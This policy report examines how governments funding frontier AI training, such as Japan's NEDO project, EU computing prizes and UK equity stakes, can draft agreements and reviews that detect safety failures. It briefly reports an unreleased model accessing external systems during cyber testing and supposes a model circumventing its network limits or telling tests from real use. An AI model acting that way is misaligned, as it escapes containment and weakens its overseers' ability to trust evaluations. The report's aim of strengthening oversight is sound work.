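# Government oversight of publicly co-funded frontier AI training programmes

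## Public co-funding of AI training and what counts as a safety failure

Governments have begun to pay part of what it costs companies and consortia to train large AI models. In Japan, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public research agency, is paying for a five-year project to build a model that handles text, images, video, sound and physical space. Under the project's basic plan of March 2026, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, outside experts score the model's performance once a year, compare the score with technical trends in Japan and abroad, and judge whether the work should continue. Model safety is not among the criteria, so officials must infer whether the training is safe largely from a plan and a yearly review.

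In public co-funding, a public body (the funder) contributes money, computing time or equity, and a developer trains the model. The funder exercises "arm's-length oversight", meaning that it reviews plans and inspects progress without directing daily work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reserves "frontier" for models that take more computation to train than any before them and that may threaten national security. Public programmes use the word more loosely, applying it also to models that are only intended to reach the frontier.

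### Forms of co-funding

A grant supports a project that the developer has proposed, whereas in commissioned research the public body orders the work and usually pays more of the cost. Japan uses both within GENIAC, its support programme for generative AI. *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026), a notice from the economy ministry, METI, lists work on preparing industrial data as commissioned and work on robotics models as grant-funded. NEDO chose a commission for its large model, FRONTia. According to GENIAC (2026), a company called Noetra is developing the model while a national research institute explores longer-term ideas. NEDO's reasons were that no Japanese company could easily buy enough processors alone and that foreign trade controls could create or destroy the market. The choice affects oversight because a body that orders the work also sets its goals, and the plan has NEDO and the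 ministry revisit the targets every year.

Much of the support comes as computing time. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced the result of a contest to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As the prize, EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, offered up to 2.5% of its capacity for a year. Japan's ministry supports another 16 model projects with computing resources (METI, *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026). A funder that owns the machines can see when a training run starts, how many processors it uses and when it stops, but this doesn't show what the model is learning. Belfield discusses usage checks on data centres in which the auditor learns whether a chip is busy but nothing about what it is computing.

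Equity makes the state a part-owner. The British Business Bank invested $20 million in Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI company, which was under 2% of a $1.1 billion round. A second public fund also invested. Governments can also combine computing time with equity. Six other UK start-ups are to receive time on public supercomputers, and the state's investment unit gets a right of first refusal on later investment in several of them, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. India covers up to 40% of selected companies' processor costs, and the Free Press Journal reported that its support for one of them, Sarvam, may become a stake of 1–2%.

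Milestone payment splits the support into tranches and ties each to a review. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, uses this method in a two-year contest. Ten teams begin with up to €3 million each, a progress review lets up to six continue, and up to three reach a last stage worth about five times the opening sum (SPRIND, *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI*, 2026). SPRIND takes no equity. A stage gate is a scheduled review at which the funder releases, changes or refuses the next tranche. NEDO also uses the term for its yearly evaluation.

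Whatever form the funding takes, a funder's powers come from the agreement it signs. A regulator's powers come from statute and can bind developers who never took public money. A customer buys access to a finished model and can test it, but has no automatic right to know how it was trained. One government may hold all three roles at once. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an essay by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that the United States and increasingly Britain now respond to AI as customers and business partners. A government that has taken shares in a developer, or promised voters a national model, has something to lose from an adverse finding that a government acting only as a regulator would not.

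Regulation may also miss some of the projects that public money supports. Belfield describes the emerging approach of 2024 as a threshold of training computation, with 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the usual figure, above which a developer faces extra scrutiny. SPRIND, by contrast, chose its teams for approaches that promise a tenfold gain on some measure such as data efficiency or energy use. If one of them delivers, a capable model could come out of a training run far below the threshold, and the funding agreement might be the main instrument that reaches it. (Belfield concedes that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his scheme.)

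### The stages of a programme

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that in practice overlap and repeat. Developers first gather and clean enormous quantities of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model processes this data, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) each time it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Next, in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises others, using human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of whether the answer is right. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

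Company staff then usually start using the finished model, or a promising checkpoint, before anyone outside has access. They use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Finally, the company releases the model, either as an online service or as weights that anyone can download.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that the danger can start before release, contrary to what product safety habits suggest. Its argument matters particularly to a funder whose money goes mostly into the earlier stages. Somebody can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse a powerful model that the public has never heard of. A model that acts as an agent, using software tools on its own to pursue a goal, can do things nobody intended while the developer is still training it. METR accepts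 that a test before release is probably necessary, but such a test comes too late to prevent any of these harms.

A training programme can go wrong before the model's weights exist. Developers can filter training data to remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, but if the filter misses some, the model can learn from them. Nobody has been harmed at that point, and testers may discover the error only months later, if they happen to ask the right question.

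eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A developer's own safety process may not fully cover internal use. The process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A funder that relied on such a process would have little assurance about a model in its first months of use.

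A yearly review may come too late. Pretraining can begin and end between reviews, so the experts may see a plan at one review and a finished base model at the next. METR points out that halting further training still leaves the existing weights on a disk, where they remain worth stealing. NEDO's plan and the European contest both aim for openly released models, which outsiders can obtain and therefore test, but nobody can recall downloaded weights if the tests go badly.

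### Three kinds of safety failure

A safety failure here means a dangerous capability, a harmful behaviour, a loss of containment, a security breach or a skipped safeguard in the programme, whether or not the developer knows of it. For an outside funder, who could know about a failure matters more than the stage at which it arises. Safety failures include those an outsider could find by reading the right documents, without the developer's help; those the developer's staff know about, which the funder learns of only if the developer chooses to disclose them; and those nobody knows about.

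A recorded failure leaves a trace in records the developer keeps anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published commitments, finds that they typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. If a policy requires a test at a certain point in training and the results file has no entry for it, anyone entitled to read both documents can see that the test is missing. The theft of a weight file is also a recorded failure, provided that the access log shows the copying, which it may not. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet met the third of five levels on a security scale from the research institute RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. An intruder skilled enough to take the weights may also be able to alter the log, leaving no record of the theft.

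When only the developer knows about a failure, the funder depends on the developer to disclose it. Suppose that during internal testing a model finds a way around the limits on its network access, and the engineers notice, close the hole and carry on. In the OpenAI case, the model touched systems belonging to other people, who might have noticed something themselves. If the model never gets that far, all the evidence stays with the developer. Test output and staff messages probably contain traces, but a funder that has not heard of the event has no reason to ask for them. The developer may also stay silent without being dishonest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grants that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and engineers who fixed a fault within the hour may sincerely think it too small to report.

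An unnoticed failure is a capability or tendency that nobody has tested for yet. For example, the model might be able to guide a novice through one step in making a pathogen, when no test covers that step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons to take this seriously: new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, results on pre-release tests are a poor guide to behaviour in real use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The report also says that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those developers knew which risk they had not ruled out, whereas in the purest case of an unnoticed failure nobody has thought to check for the risk.

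A failure can move from one of these classes to another. A new test can show the developer a tendency that had gone unnoticed, and the failure becomes a recorded one if the developer must enter the result in a file that the funder may read. The difficult cases fall between private knowledge and ignorance, where a developer suspects a failure but does not investigate it. In these cases no document is missing and nobody has concealed a result, because the developer never produced one.

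### Why the developer knows more

Economists call the relation between funder and developer a principal-agent problem. The funder (the principal) pays the developer (the agent) for work that the developer knows more about, and the two want somewhat different things. A householder has the same problem with a builder, because the wiring can't be seen once the walls are plastered. The funder cannot see some of the developer's conduct, such as how thoroughly it tested the model, or some of its information, above all what the tests revealed.

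The funder has the advantage of knowing from the outset that the project exists. Until recently, Belfield notes, governments learned of a new cutting-edge model when the company announced it or chose to warn them. But people often discover what a model can do only after training or even deploying it, and the developer's staff will normally find out first.

Developers also have reasons to stress good news. SPRIND will drop at least four of its ten teams after the first stage, and NEDO's experts decide whether a project continues based on performance and technical trends. A developer that reports an alarming result just before such a review puts its next tranche at risk, and it cannot use the processor hours it spends on safety tests to raise its scores. Private competition adds to the pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the pace of development can create pressure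 to put speed ahead of risk management. A developer may still report bad results because it wants a second contract or fears what will happen if the funder learns the truth from someone else. The strength of these motives presumably depends on how much it needs the public money. A company that has raised a billion dollars privately, for example, can risk disappointing a public funder that holds a 2% stake.

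The usual remedy is to pay outsiders to monitor the work. NEDO is commissioning outside help to check the progress of its model project, examine the developer's future plans and set up a monitoring system, because the technology changes so quickly and unevenly that the quality of its decisions depends heavily on having current, detailed information. This helps, but it also adds a step between the developer and the government. NEDO designs projects in response to directives from the economy ministry and other parts of government, so information about the training run passes from the developer to a monitor, then to NEDO and the ministry before it reaches a minister, and people can soften bad news at every step.

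Better incentives can encourage a developer to disclose what it privately knows, and a right to inspect can uncover failures it has recorded. Neither does much about failures the developer has not noticed, which someone has to test for. Incentives can even discourage that testing if every bad result threatens the next payment but leaving a question untested does not.

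## Writing the agreement: what the funder may see and when

A funder can use a right to inspect to find recorded failures only if the agreement's wording covers the records of a training run. American and European funders usually start from standard terms that officials wrote for universities, laboratories and building works. A developer's lawyers will read those terms closely once the funder asks for records the developer would rather not share.

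### Grants, cooperative agreements and other instruments

Under the *Money and Finance* title of the U.S. Code, a federal agency ordinarily uses one of three instruments. It uses a procurement contract to buy something for the government's own benefit, and a grant or a cooperative agreement to support somebody else's work for a public purpose. The choice between a grant and a cooperative agreement depends only on whether "substantial involvement" is expected between the agency and the recipient during the work. If it is, section 6305 prescribes a cooperative agreement, and if not, section 6304 prescribes a grant. Neither section defines "substantial".

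A funder that only reads reports and visits the site can work under a grant. Approving the test plan or the start of each training phase, or helping to run evaluations, looks more like substantial involvement, and an agency that wants this role should choose a cooperative agreement at the outset. Otherwise the developer can fairly object that both sides signed expecting the agency not to be substantially involved. Section 6308 permits different instruments for different parts of a jointly financed project when the money comes from more than one programme or appropriation. In such a project, an agency might put data preparation under a grant and the training run under a cooperative agreement. Both instruments can transfer any "thing of value", which presumably includes computing time.

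The detailed conditions are in *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), usually called Part 200, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Its rules on award terms, monitoring, access to records and remedies apply, with a few exceptions, only to grants and cooperative agreements. They therefore don't cover a purchase of shares or an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that Congress allows certain agencies to use in place of the three ordinary instruments, often for research and prototypes. The parties to an other transaction negotiate reporting, access, ownership of results and grounds for stopping, within whatever limits the authorising statute sets. A funder that knows what to ask for can write in access to checkpoints without being bound by the limits in Part 200, but an unprepared funder may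 end up with fewer rights than an ordinary grant would have given it.

Part 200 does not automatically bind a company, even under a grant. Agencies must apply it to bodies such as states and local governments, but they "may" apply most of it to for-profit organisations. The Department of Energy does so, according to the eCFR's *Applicability*. The Defense Department leaves more to the official who signs the award, who may use the department's standard monitoring provisions for a company or write equivalent ones, according to the eCFR's *Monitoring and reporting program and financial performance*. The regular outside audit of award spending does not automatically cover companies.

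These rules may soon change. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) describes a plan to rewrite Part 200 by 42 agencies, including the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office responsible for it. The National Law Review notes that the rewrite would turn what is formally guidance into regulation. It would also give agencies new powers to terminate an award whenever that is in the agency's interest, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, and to suspend any award for up to 90 days, according to the law firm Akin's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*. Neither power would give a funder more information about a training run.

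The current text stands for now. A stopgap budget law signed on 2 September blocks the rewrite, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) adds that the block covers any substantially similar rule through 11 December. OMB was still arranging consultations with tribal governments in November, according to The Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026).

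### Reports, visits and access

The eCFR's *Monitoring and reporting program performance* (section 200.329 of Part 200) gives the recipient of a federal award the first duty to monitor its own compliance, and requires it to report to the agency at least once a year. The agency may not ask for reports more often than quarterly unless it has imposed a special condition. A yearly report is due within 90 days after the period ends, so a fault that the developer finds on the first day of the year may not reach the funder until 455 days later. Quarterly reporting cuts the longest wait to about four months, but a developer can still complete a whole pretraining run in that time. The agency may require extra reports for construction projects because it relies on technical inspections at the site. The section has no equivalent provision for computing clusters.

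Reports compare what the recipient achieved with the goals in the award, and agencies should not ask for information they do not need to monitor or evaluate the award. If those goals consist of benchmark scores, a developer can call a question about biological misuse irrelevant. The funder can address this by making safety a goal. Section 200.211 requires the award to state its performance goals, where applicable, and how the agency will assess performance, so the funder can use those terms to specify which tests it expects and when.

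Enforcement also depends on the award's terms. Under section 200.339 in the eCFR, the agency can act if the recipient has broken the law or a term of the award. It may add conditions and, if these don't work, withhold payments, disallow costs, or suspend or terminate the award. A developer whose model turns out to be dangerous is not in breach if no term covers the danger. The agency can also end an award that no longer serves its goals or priorities, where the law and the award's terms allow.

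Between reports, the recipient must notify the agency of any "significant development", which includes problems, delays or adverse conditions that will affect its ability to meet milestones or objectives. A containment failure that engineers quickly repair causes no delay, so on a natural reading the recipient doesn't have to report it. The separate duty of prompt disclosure in section 200.113 covers fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest, gratuities and false claims. A funder that wants to hear about safety incidents therefore needs a separate clause with its own deadlines.

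Section 200.337 gives the agency broader access. The agency has a right to "any records of the recipient or subrecipient pertinent to the Federal award", for audits, site visits or any other official use. It may also interview staff about those records or about the award in general. Interviews may be more useful to a safety funder than documents, because engineers can describe things they noticed but never wrote down. The right of access lasts as long as the recipient keeps the records.

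However, the last sentence of the same section forbids agencies to impose "any other access requirements". A right to query the model, or to connect the funder's own monitoring software to the cluster, is arguably such a requirement. Section 200.100 likewise forbids additional requirements unless Part 200's own exceptions, its rules on the contents of an award, or another law or executive order allow them. A careful drafter would therefore make tests and monitoring part of the funded work and list the results among the developer's deliverables. The funder would then receive them as performance of the award, without relying on the access rule. It is uncertain whether this would also work for a live connection.

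Part 200 allows closer supervision of riskier recipients. Under section 200.208, an agency may add monitoring, require prior approvals or withhold authority to begin the next phase until it has evidence of acceptable performance. It must base these conditions on a risk assessment or on the recipient's past compliance, finances or ability to meet the goals. The risk assessment may cover cybersecurity, but the agency must have described its risk criteria in the original funding announcement. Officials who first consider model safety after choosing a developer may therefore be unable to use it as a risk criterion.

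An American "fixed amount award" pays when agreed milestones are met, without routine checks of the recipient's costs. Agencies may not use it in programmes that require cost sharing, where the recipient has to pay part of the cost. So although this kind of award would seem to suit a training programme with stage gates, a programme that obliges the developer to contribute would have to use an ordinary award and write the gates into its terms.

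### Which files count as records

Part 200 lists "financial records, supporting documentation, and statistical records" as examples of what a recipient must keep. The list is open-ended, but it comes from accounting, and some of the files that matter for model safety fit it better than others.

The funder has the strongest case for seeing the training logs, which are statistical records of the funded work in a fairly literal sense. Software writes them automatically during the run, recording the model's error rate, the settings, hardware faults and restarts. They would show whether the developer changed the settings or ran for longer than planned. If the developer trains several models on one cluster and only one receives public money, it may hand over just an extract, and the funder then has to trust the person who made it.

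Evaluation transcripts are the full text of a model's exchanges during a test. If the award pays for the tests, the transcripts are clearly pertinent to it. If the developer has a separate safety team run the tests at its own expense, it can argue that only the summary belongs to the project. A summary might report that the model failed 98 of 100 dangerous tasks. The transcripts would show whether the model lacked the ability, refused to try, or crashed because the tester had set up the software badly, and each of these calls for a different response.

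A checkpoint is harder to classify, because it is more a product of the work than an account of it. Copyright may give the funder another claim to it. NADO (2024), an American association of development organisations, reproduces section 200.315, which reserves for the agency a "royalty-free, nonexclusive, and irrevocable right" to use, for federal purposes, copyrightable works developed under an award. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, and a licence to use a work does not oblige the developer to save every version of it. The agreement should therefore say which checkpoints the developer must keep. The main objection to keeping many is security, since each one could be stolen. Storage is a smaller concern. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so a weekly copy for a year comes to about 42 terabytes, which costs very little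 compared with the training itself.

The developer's own incident files are likely to cause the most argument. They may concern internal use of the model by staff who did not charge their time to the award, and a company that expects trouble may have its lawyers run the investigation and claim legal privilege over the results. The parties could still be disputing what counts as "pertinent" after the training run ends. Naming all four kinds of file in the award as award records would be safer. The standard retention period of three years after the final financial report would then cover them, and the agency can extend it by written notice.

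Developers will worry about what happens to files that leave the building. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government documents. Under section 200.338, records that stay with the recipient are generally outside the Act, while those handed to an agency generally come under it, subject to its exemptions. Both sides may therefore prefer that officials read sensitive files on the developer's premises. The funder then has no copy to compare with later versions, but it can keep a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If anyone later changes even one character, the file will no longer match the hash, although a match does not prove that the original file was accurate.

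### Subcontractors and cloud providers

If a developer trains its model on rented machines, some of the best evidence belongs to the cloud provider. The provider's logs can show who copied a weight file or how many processors ran overnight, and a dishonest developer would find them harder to alter than its own logs.

American rules divide a recipient's partners into subrecipients, which carry out part of the funded project, and contractors, which sell goods or services to it. A research institute that trains part of the model is a subrecipient, and section 200.337 covers its records. A cloud provider has nearly all the characteristics of a contractor because it sells similar services to many customers in a competitive market as part of its normal business. The Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (2026) states that compliance requirements "normally do not flow down to contractors".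 The agency has no direct legal relationship with either kind of partner.

The rule has an exception when a contractor is responsible for meeting a programme requirement. The recipient must then state that responsibility in the contract and review the contractor's records. If an award made protecting the weights a programme requirement, and made the cloud provider responsible for part of it, the developer would have to examine the provider's access logs. The funder could then read the developer's review, because it would be an award record. A large provider may refuse to change its standard contract for one customer, so the developer should agree the terms before it rents the machines. The problem mostly disappears when the public body supplies the computing time and holds the logs itself.

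An outside testing company is probably a contractor too, and its confidentiality agreement with the developer may prevent it from speaking to anyone else. A sentence in the funding agreement can require the developer to let its testers share information with the funder despite that confidentiality agreement.

### The European model agreement

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, uses a standard contract for its grants. The current edition is the European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement for the Horizon Europe Programme* (1 June 2026). Since the programme began in 2021, the contract has given the funder broader formal rights than Part 200 does.

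Throughout the project, the developer keeps an online account of milestones, deliverables and critical risks up to date. It also files a technical and financial report at the end of each reporting period and must inform the funder immediately of events likely to affect or delay the work. The online account is useful for a training project because the developer can enter a new risk without waiting for the end of the period. But the developer decides which risks are critical, and it will probably think first of delivery risks, such as late chips and departing engineers, unless the project plan names specific safety risks.

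The developer must keep records that prove it carried out the project properly, normally for five years after the final payment. For what those records should contain, the agreement refers to the accepted standards of the field. That works for clinical trials, where the contents of a trial file are well established, but it gives little guidance for AI training, which has no comparably settled practice on which logs and checkpoints to keep.

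The funder can follow up with checks and audits of whether the work and costs comply with the agreement, and with project reviews. Reviews matter most for detecting safety failures because they deal with the technical work itself, can take place while the project is running and can include a site visit. Reviewers may demand information beyond the reports already submitted, which avoids much of the American dispute over "pertinent" records. The funder may bring in outside experts, though the developer can object to them on grounds of commercial confidentiality or conflict of interest. The field has few qualified reviewers, and many of them have worked for a competitor, so the developer could often find grounds to object.

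The developer must also ensure that the funder can exercise its rights towards subcontractors. But a cloud provider that only rents out processors is probably selling a service rather than performing part of the project as a subcontractor, which would leave the same gap as in the United States. Further duties could go into Annex 5, which contains the agreement's more specific rules. The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), a commentary on the EU's standard terms, covers both this annex and the common articles. The EUROPA consortium won its computing time as a prize, so the Horizon terms would bind it only if its own contract adopted them.

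### What to require before, during and after training

Neither set of standard terms specifies what a funder should ask about a training run. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, and to share unpublished details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies might share: dates, computing use, training data, predicted capabilities, monitoring plans, the cluster, security and the people who will test the model.

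Several of these items are more useful together than alone because the funder can check whether they are consistent. For example, a developer might plan to run 10,000 chips for 60 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and working at 40% of that speed. That comes to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, if the model uses all its parameters for every token. A model with 400 billion parameters would then need about 8.6 trillion tokens to use that many operations. If the developer has declared half that much data, or the cluster stays busy for 90 days instead of the planned 60, the funder can ask about that specific discrepancy.

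Belfield would extend the comparison to predicted capabilities, using "scaling laws", the observed relationships between a model's inputs and its performance. This is less reliable because, as he accepts, surprises happen during training, and because the method would fail for SPRIND's teams if they achieve the efficiency gains they promise. Matching figures also show only that the declared run is internally consistent, and would not reveal a second run elsewhere.

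Risk thresholds need precise wording. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of company practices, provides a good test of a threshold, which is whether several observers with the same information would agree on whether the model has met it. "Completes three of the ten listed intrusion tasks without help" passes this test, but "significant assistance to attackers" is too vague. The catalogue also recommends lower buffer thresholds, which trigger action before a model reaches the dangerous level, and preparations to pause if the model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. According to the catalogue, nobody is likely to write a set of tests that reliably detects every identified risk, so the agreement should let other evidence trigger a response as well.

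Belfield concentrates on what a company can disclose before the run begins. A funding agreement also has to cover changes of plan, and the files that remain afterwards. Written as contract rights, the whole set might look like this:

| Right to receive or inspect | Timing | Failure it could reveal | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted capabilities, with the evidence for them | Before training; updated after major tests | A run expected to cross a risk threshold before safeguards are ready; a model far stronger than forecast | Low if forecasts exist; competitors would value them |
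| Computing budget, dates, location and owner of the cluster | Before training, then monthly totals | An undeclared extension or extra run on the same machines | Exposes costs and the likely release date |
| Description of training data and filters | Before training and at each change | Hazardous biological data that the developer did not filter out | High: the data may be a trade secret, and disclosure may invite copyright claims |
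| Risk thresholds and stopping conditions | Fixed in the agreement | Training that continues after a result that should have stopped it | Little paperwork, but less freedom to carry on |
| Test schedule, with testers, resources and weeks allowed | Before training | Skipped, late or rushed tests | Low; companies often name their testers later anyway |
| Security measures | Before training, then during visits | Weak protection of the weights | Modest effort; a leaked copy could help an attacker |
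| Departures from the plan | Within days of the decision | A dropped test, changed data or a weakened threshold | Staff time, and arguments over what counts |
| Full test results and transcripts | At agreed checkpoints | A dangerous capability missing from the summary; a badly run test | Moderate: staff must remove secrets first |
| Incident files and staff interviews | On request, during training and internal use | Loss of containment or another fault known only to staff | Legal exposure; engineers may write less frankly |
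| Saved checkpoints, training logs and cloud access logs | For a fixed period after training | Theft; a harmful tendency that nobody had tested for | Cheap to store, expensive to protect |

Belfield argues that the burden is small because companies already hold everything on his list. This is plausible for a large developer that has made the Seoul commitments. A consortium formed to win public computing time may never have produced a capability forecast, so the funder would be asking for new work. The funder should probably pay for it, since the first forecast is also the first time anyone has to write down what the model might be able to do.

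The row on departures deserves more attention than it is likely to get in negotiation. Plans for long technical projects often change for good reasons, but if the developer can revise the test schedule without telling anyone, the funder will compare the results with an outdated plan. The agreement can reduce argument by listing the changes that count as departures, such as any change to a test, tester, threshold or data source, and any use of computing more than 10% above budget. It should also treat prompt notice as compliance, so that reporting a change does not in itself endanger the next tranche of funding.

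Most of these rights help with failures that somebody has recorded or at least knows about. Saved checkpoints can do more. When a tester thinks of a new question a year later, the developer can put it to the old model and find out when the tendency first appeared. (What access the funder or its testers should have to the model is a separate matter.)

### Light or close involvement

Developers have a fair case for keeping the funder at a distance, because training decisions cannot wait for a committee. If a run on 10,000 chips stops for a day while officials consider a change, the idle chips waste $480,000, assuming each costs $2 an hour.

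Trade secrets are a second concern, because each additional reader could leak them. Belfield notes that companies may regard dates, computing use and data as commercially sensitive, since competitors could infer costs and release plans from them. He partly answers this concern by saying that a company should face no difficulty under competition law if it gives such information to a government rather than privately to a few rivals. Companies would be less comfortable sharing it with a government that also owns shares in a rival developer.

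The funder has its own reasons to limit its involvement. Few people can tell a harmless restart from a worrying change in a training log, and developers can usually pay them more than a ministry can. A funder that approves a test plan has also partly adopted it, so if the model later causes harm, the victims may seek compensation from the state. How a court would respond depends on the country and the facts. Approval also gives the officials involved a personal reason not to discover that the plan was inadequate.

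The other side has essentially one strong argument, which is that the developer knows more than the funder. A distant funder reads what the developer chooses to write. Suppose the plan gives outside testers three weeks with a checkpoint, but the checkpoint arrives late and they get four days. The developer could truthfully report that the tests took place and found nothing alarming. Anyone who had been in the building that week would know how little this meant, but a distant funder would have to think to ask how long the testers had.

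The arguments for keeping the funder at a distance apply more to directing the work than to seeing it. An official can read a log without delaying anyone, and one who gives no instructions takes on less responsibility for the result. This favours giving the funder wide access but requiring its approval rarely, perhaps only at the start of training and at the thresholds in the agreement. The objections about secrets and staff still apply to access. Reading files on site eases the concern about secrets. To address the concern about staff, the funder can choose a few files without warning, examine them thoroughly and leave the rest unread. In the United States, a cooperative agreement is the safer instrument for this arrangement, even if the agency intends to approve very little.

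The funder's involvement can also increase with the model's risk. A small model similar to last year's products doesn't need a resident inspector. The agreement could start with quarterly reports, then add interviews, transcripts and more frequent visits once the model reaches a buffer threshold. But the developer runs the tests that would trigger this scrutiny, so it has a reason to run them late or less rigorously. A second trigger based on computing use would be harder to avoid, particularly on publicly owned machines. The agreement needs both triggers because computing use alone would miss an unusually efficient model.

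What a funder can obtain depends on how badly the developer wants its support. A public body that supplies most of the computing time can insist on nearly everything in the table, but a shareholder with 2% would do better to press for the test schedule, prompt notice of departures from it, and the right to interview staff. These cost the developer little money and reveal few secrets. A general right to "all relevant information" is weaker than it sounds, because the developer would initially decide what was relevant.

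## Reviewing plans and progress in current national programmes

A funding agreement gives the funder its rights, but what the funder learns also depends on who reviews the work, how often they meet and what they ask. NEDO has published the basic plan, call for proposals and contract terms for Japan's multimodal project, so readers can follow that project in some detail.

### Japan's project and its reviewers

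In its call for proposals, NEDO offered up to 383.4 billion yen per proposal for fiscal 2026 (April 2026 to March 2027). Applicants had four weeks to bid. Bids had to cover the whole project, both the model and the longer-term research, and include a proposed budget for the remaining four years. NEDO chose a joint bid by Noetra, a company formerly named Japan AI Foundation Model Development, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

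The project runs to March 2031, but the first contract ends in March 2028. NEDO's standard contract for commissioned work, *業務委託契約標準契約書* (2026), allows the agency to evaluate the technology partway through, change the contract based on the result and decline to sign the next one. NEDO planned to sign the first contract in late August 2026, so it can withdraw after about nineteen months without terminating a contract. The stage gates, which begin in fiscal 2026, give it earlier opportunities to withdraw.

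Several bodies share the reviewing. A governing board at METI, the economy ministry, sets and revises the goals. A technical committee at NEDO meets as needed and advises on whether the plan and the team are good enough to meet those goals. A committee of outside experts conducts the stage gate, and a NEDO employee manages the project. Under the basic plan, NEDO may also appoint an outside project leader to direct the participants' research under that manager. Such a leader would see much more than a committee that meets a few times a year, but would also be partly responsible for the work under review.

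The published documents differ on how often the reviewers meet. NEDO's plan and call provide for a stage gate every year, while the ministry's April 2026 plan for evaluating the NEDO project provides for a check-in every quarter and a stage gate every half-year. At the check-ins, experts review progress, risks and outside developments and correct the project's course. One of the half-yearly gates is used to approve the following year's budget request and the other to approve payment. The two schedules are compatible if NEDO counts both half-yearly gates as a single yearly evaluation. The ministry also intends to publish the results of the gates as far as confidentiality allows.

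The frequency of reviews matters because a training run can be short. If a run lasts 60 days and starts at a random point in the review cycle, a yearly review has about a one in six chance of falling within it. The chance rises to one in three for a half-yearly review and two in three for a quarterly one. Reviewers who meet after the run can still examine the model and the records, but they can ask for tests on an intermediate checkpoint only if the developer saved it.

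NEDO can monitor the work between meetings because its call requires the developer to send prompt and accurate progress reports to both NEDO and the ministry, in a form and at a frequency that NEDO sets. If the form includes test results, NEDO could learn of a bad result within weeks.

### What the Japanese reviewers look for

Outside experts assessed the bids for NEDO's call under seven headings: fit with the project's purpose, target performance, soundness of the plan, track record, the range of people involved, the route to practical use, and publication of results. None of the headings is model safety, although some of the questions under them are closely related to it.

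One question is whether the bidder has identified the main risks, "technology, data, computing resources and the like", and prepared countermeasures. Because this question falls under the soundness of the plan, a bidder would more naturally write about late chip deliveries or poor data, though a reviewer could also treat a dangerous capability as a technical risk. Another question is whether it is clear who takes decisions and who reports to whom. A reviewer could use this to ask who has the authority to stop a training run, and whether that person's bonus depends on finishing it.

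The criteria deal more directly with theft and copying. Bidders had to show that they would respect intellectual property in data and existing models, and that they and their research partners had measures against technology leakage. They also completed a checklist on information management, at first without attaching evidence. NEDO may impose conditions on a bidder whose measures look inadequate, and it checks the measures again after selection. These checks should help to protect the model's weights from theft, but they do not cover whether the model itself could behave dangerously.

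Another heading partly works against this protection. NEDO wants talented developers to join from other organisations, including partway through the project, and wants the team to work with groups abroad. Each newcomer with access to the weights is another person who could copy them. But newcomers may also notice faults that the original team has stopped seeing, and those who expect to return to another employer may be more willing to mention them.

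The scoring rewarded some public aims that have little to do with performance. Bidders earned extra points if they held official certificates for supporting women's careers, parents or young workers, or if a smaller company had an important part in the work. The same system could have awarded a few points for a credible safety plan. Those points might not have changed the result, but every bidder would have had to write one.

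Once work begins, the reviewers concentrate on the model's performance. NEDO expects to use established benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and to revise the measures every year because no settled ones exist for models that combine text, images and other inputs. Some revision is sensible, since a benchmark chosen in 2026 would probably be useless by 2031, but annual revision also lets officials replace a measure on which the model does badly. The ministry that convenes the board revising the goals has also promised the country a competitive model, so outside members need to ask why a measure was dropped.

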